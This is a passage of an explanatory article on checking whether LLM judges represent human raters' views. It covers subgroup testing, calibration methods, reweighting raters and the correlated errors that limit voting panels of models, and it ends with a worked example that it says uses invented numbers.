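In simulations with 200 texts, the test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 texts, it accepted 88% of the more accurate judges. On 20 real datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 when the researchers used each judge's best prompt. The result depended mostly on the task. Every judge passed the test when predicting star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating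 how persuasive an argument is.

### Testing each group

Four models passed *AltRA-Test* on the DICES-350 conversations when the researchers pooled all 123 original raters. The researchers also tested the models on 13 groups of raters defined by age, education, gender and race. Of the four, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed with the 22 Latinx raters, and one of those versions, GPT-5.6 Luna, also failed in two other groups.

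A pooled test can easily miss such a failure. Latinx raters are 18% of the pool, so about 55% of random three-person panels include none. If a judge's agreement with Latinx raters alone fell by 10 percentage points, its agreement across the pool would fall by less than two.

But the three models failed narrowly, and the minimum for passing was higher in this group. Latinx raters agreed with one another more than raters in any other group (0.25), so their minimum was about 0.18. For White raters, whose agreement was 0.14, it was about 0.05. A judge could therefore fail with Latinx raters and pass with White raters even if it matched both equally well. The test resamples texts and ratings, but it doesn't account for the possibility that these 22 people are unusual.

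A good judge can also fail because it has to pass many tests. If it has an 88% chance of passing in each group and the tests are independent, its chance of passing in all 13 is only 19% (0.88¹³). At 98% per group, the chance is 77%. The real chances should be higher because the groups overlap, since each rater is counted by age, education, gender and race. A developer can limit the problem by choosing a few important groups in advance and collecting more texts for them.

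Each text also needs at least three ratings from every group tested. Most of POPQUORN's Reddit comments have too few Black or Asian raters for that.

### Fitting a judge's scores to a human sample

A judge that fails may still contain useful information. It might rank comments correctly from least to most offensive but give every one of them too high a score. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, correct such errors with a method called Bridge, which needs only the judge's output and a small set of human ratings. With two possible answers, its simplest form is

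predicted share of people = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))))

Here p is the judge's probability for "offensive", and the developer chooses a and b to fit the human ratings. Changing a makes the judge stricter or more lenient overall, and setting b below 1 makes it less certain. In the earlier calculation, preference training turned a 62% majority into a probability of 99.3%. With a = 0 and b = 0.1, the formula turns that back into 62%.

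Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on six judges, using 20 to 320 human ratings. The ratings came from BigGen Bench, where people scored chatbot replies against detailed rubrics, and from Chatbot Arena, where users chose the better of two replies. On both datasets, the corrected judges were, on average, more accurate than the uncorrected ones, and their probabilities matched people's answers better. Showing the judge a few rated examples in its prompt worked poorly by comparison.

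The method can also show which features of a text judges and people weigh differently. All six judges favoured long replies less than people did. JudgeBiasBench found that padding can mislead judges, but a developer who responds by penalising length could move a judge further from people's preferences.

Changing a and b does not change the order in which a judge ranks comments, unless b is negative, which reverses it. The correction also moves the judge's scores towards those of the people who supplied the ratings, and Chatbot Arena's users are not the general population.

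A simpler correction works when the goal is to estimate a total. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 comments and calls 50% of them offensive. The developer picks 200 at random and has one person label each. The judge wrongly calls 16% of these offensive and misses another 4% that people call offensive, so it overestimates by 12 percentage points. Subtracting this from 50% gives a corrected estimate of 38%.

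This correction removes the bias but saves little human labeling. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 3.4 for the 200 human labels alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

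### Training on many people's ratings

With thousands of ratings, a developer can train a new judge. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) did this for summaries of public debates. The researchers collected 3,000 Americans' opinions on ten questions, including tariffs and tipping, and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether it suited policymakers.

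Ordinary judges received the same instructions, and their correlation with people's ratings did not exceed 0.4 on any of the four qualities. The researchers then trained DeliberationJudge, a small model that produces scores instead of text, on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings. On the remaining 900, its overall correlation with people's ratings was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It took 0.03 seconds per judgment, while most of the others took more than eight seconds.

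The comparison probably overstates how well DeliberationJudge performs. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers split the ratings randomly between training and testing, so the judge had almost certainly been trained on other people's ratings of the test summaries. The same ten questions also appeared in both sets, so the 0.48 may not hold for new questions. But each test score came from one person, and no judge can predict one person's opinion perfectly.

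### Changing whose ratings count

A larger set of raters can still be unrepresentative. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow a solution from citizens' assemblies, which use a lottery to choose members who together resemble the public. They started with 1,394 people who had rated chatbot replies and drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained one model on only the panel's preferences and another on everyone's preferences, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn.

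GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers to 3,000 questions by 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The model trained on the panel beat the unweighted model, which was trained on all the raters, 61.8% of the time. The weighted model beat the unweighted model only 52.0% of the time.

In theory, the weighted method gives the average result of all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so the single panel's much larger gain must have another cause, such as a lucky draw or the training itself. The panel supplied a tenth as much data, so training repeated each of its preferences about ten times as often. Shorter training reduced the gains only modestly, but the researchers didn't try a second panel. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and the final scores came from an AI judge. The small weighted result is the better guide to what reweighting achieves.

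Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained seven models on different subsets of the ratings. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on female participants' ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on male participants' ratings.

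How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority answer. But each reply had about three ratings, so keeping them all also meant training on roughly three times as much data. Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily make a model more representative.

Both experiments trained chatbots rather than judges. Developers could apply the same methods to reward models, but neither experiment shows how much a judge would improve.

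### Why ten models are not ten citizens

Some developers have several models vote instead. The case for this comes from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If n voters each have a probability p of being right and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ [n!/(k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2. Nine voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time. For a judge that is meant to represent a population, "right" means giving the population's majority answer. A vote therefore makes matters worse on texts where most models lean the wrong way.

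Kohli tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On average, the models matched the people's majority answer about 68% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a vote among the nine would have matched that answer about 94% of the time. The vote matched it 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models got 51 pairs wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they still differed from the majority answer 9% of the time.

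The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Shared errors limit a panel of models just as they limit repeated estimates from one model. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, which makes nine models worth 2.2 votes. Ten would also be worth 2.2, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. By Kohli's estimate, ten human raters were worth 5.8 votes on the same task and 4.0 and 4.8 on two others. People also make some of the same mistakes, because some questions are harder than others, but they share far fewer than the models do. The human estimate treats raters as interchangeable, so ten people from similar backgrounds might be worth less.

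Mixing companies helps little. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may not achieve much. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

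p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, the share of false claims that both accept is 9.8% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured the same drop in correlation when they paired open models from different families and read the models' answers from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the answers another way.

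Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a developer without the correct answers couldn't tell which one.

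Most of these tasks have a correct answer, so they don't measure how closely a panel's split on a contested comment matches the public's split. The results still suggest that human ratings are more useful for finding the best single judge than for checking a panel's vote.

### A procedure for one judge and one population

Suppose a news site wants a judge to estimate how offensive its readers would find each comment. The numbers that follow are invented.

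The site first defines the population as its registered adult readers, of whom 80% are under 60 and 20% are 60 or older. It then decides what the judge must get right, because each meaning of "represent" needs a different test.

| What the judge should represent | What it returns | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The majority answer | One label | *AltRA-Test*, with ratings drawn in proportion to group size |
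| The average | A percentage | Gap between the judge's percentage and the readers' |
| The answer distribution | A probability for each option | Similarity score s, reported next to the score of an even spread |
| Each group equally well | Any of these | The same test within each group |

The site's operators choose the average and want it to be right for both age groups. Before collecting any data, they decide to accept an average error of up to 5 percentage points in either group.

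Next, the site draws 400 comments at random from those the judge will see. It recruits 200 readers, half from each age group, and each rates 20 comments, so every comment gets ten ratings, five from each group. Spreading the ratings across many readers limits the influence of any one harsh reader. Older readers are overrepresented in this sample, so for any overall figure the site weights the younger group's average by 0.8 and the older group's by 0.2. The weighting reduces precision to about what 147 readers drawn at random would give.

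The site sets aside 100 comments, and the 50 readers who rated them, to correct the judge. It tests the judge on the other 300 comments, asking for a separate estimate for each age group.

| Average share who find a comment offensive | Under 60 | 60 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings | 22% | 40% |
| Judge's estimate | 34% | 41% |
| Judge's error | +12 points | +1 point |
| Error after subtracting the overall error from both | +2.2 points | −8.8 points |

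If the share of comments each reader calls offensive has a standard deviation of 20 points across readers, each group's average has a standard error of about 2.3 points (20/√75). The judge clearly fails for younger readers. Its overall error is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 1 = 9.8 points, but subtracting 9.8 from every estimate would make it fail for older readers instead. The site therefore uses the 100 reserved comments to fit a separate correction for each group.

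The site then tests the corrected judge on the 300 comments. The average error can be near zero just because positive and negative errors cancel, so the site also calculates the squared error for each comment and subtracts the part that comes from having only five ratings per group. If the judge still ranks comments badly, the site needs a different prompt, a different model or human moderators. It shouldn't keep adjusting the correction until the judge passes, because the 300 comments would then no longer be an independent test.

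The site repeats the test whenever the provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt. It can reuse the 300 comments and their ratings if it keeps them private, so that they don't end up in a model's training data. Because both versions of the judge are compared with the same ratings, a change in the results can't come from a different choice of readers. The ratings go out of date as the readership, the news and slang change, and the site then needs new comments and new raters.
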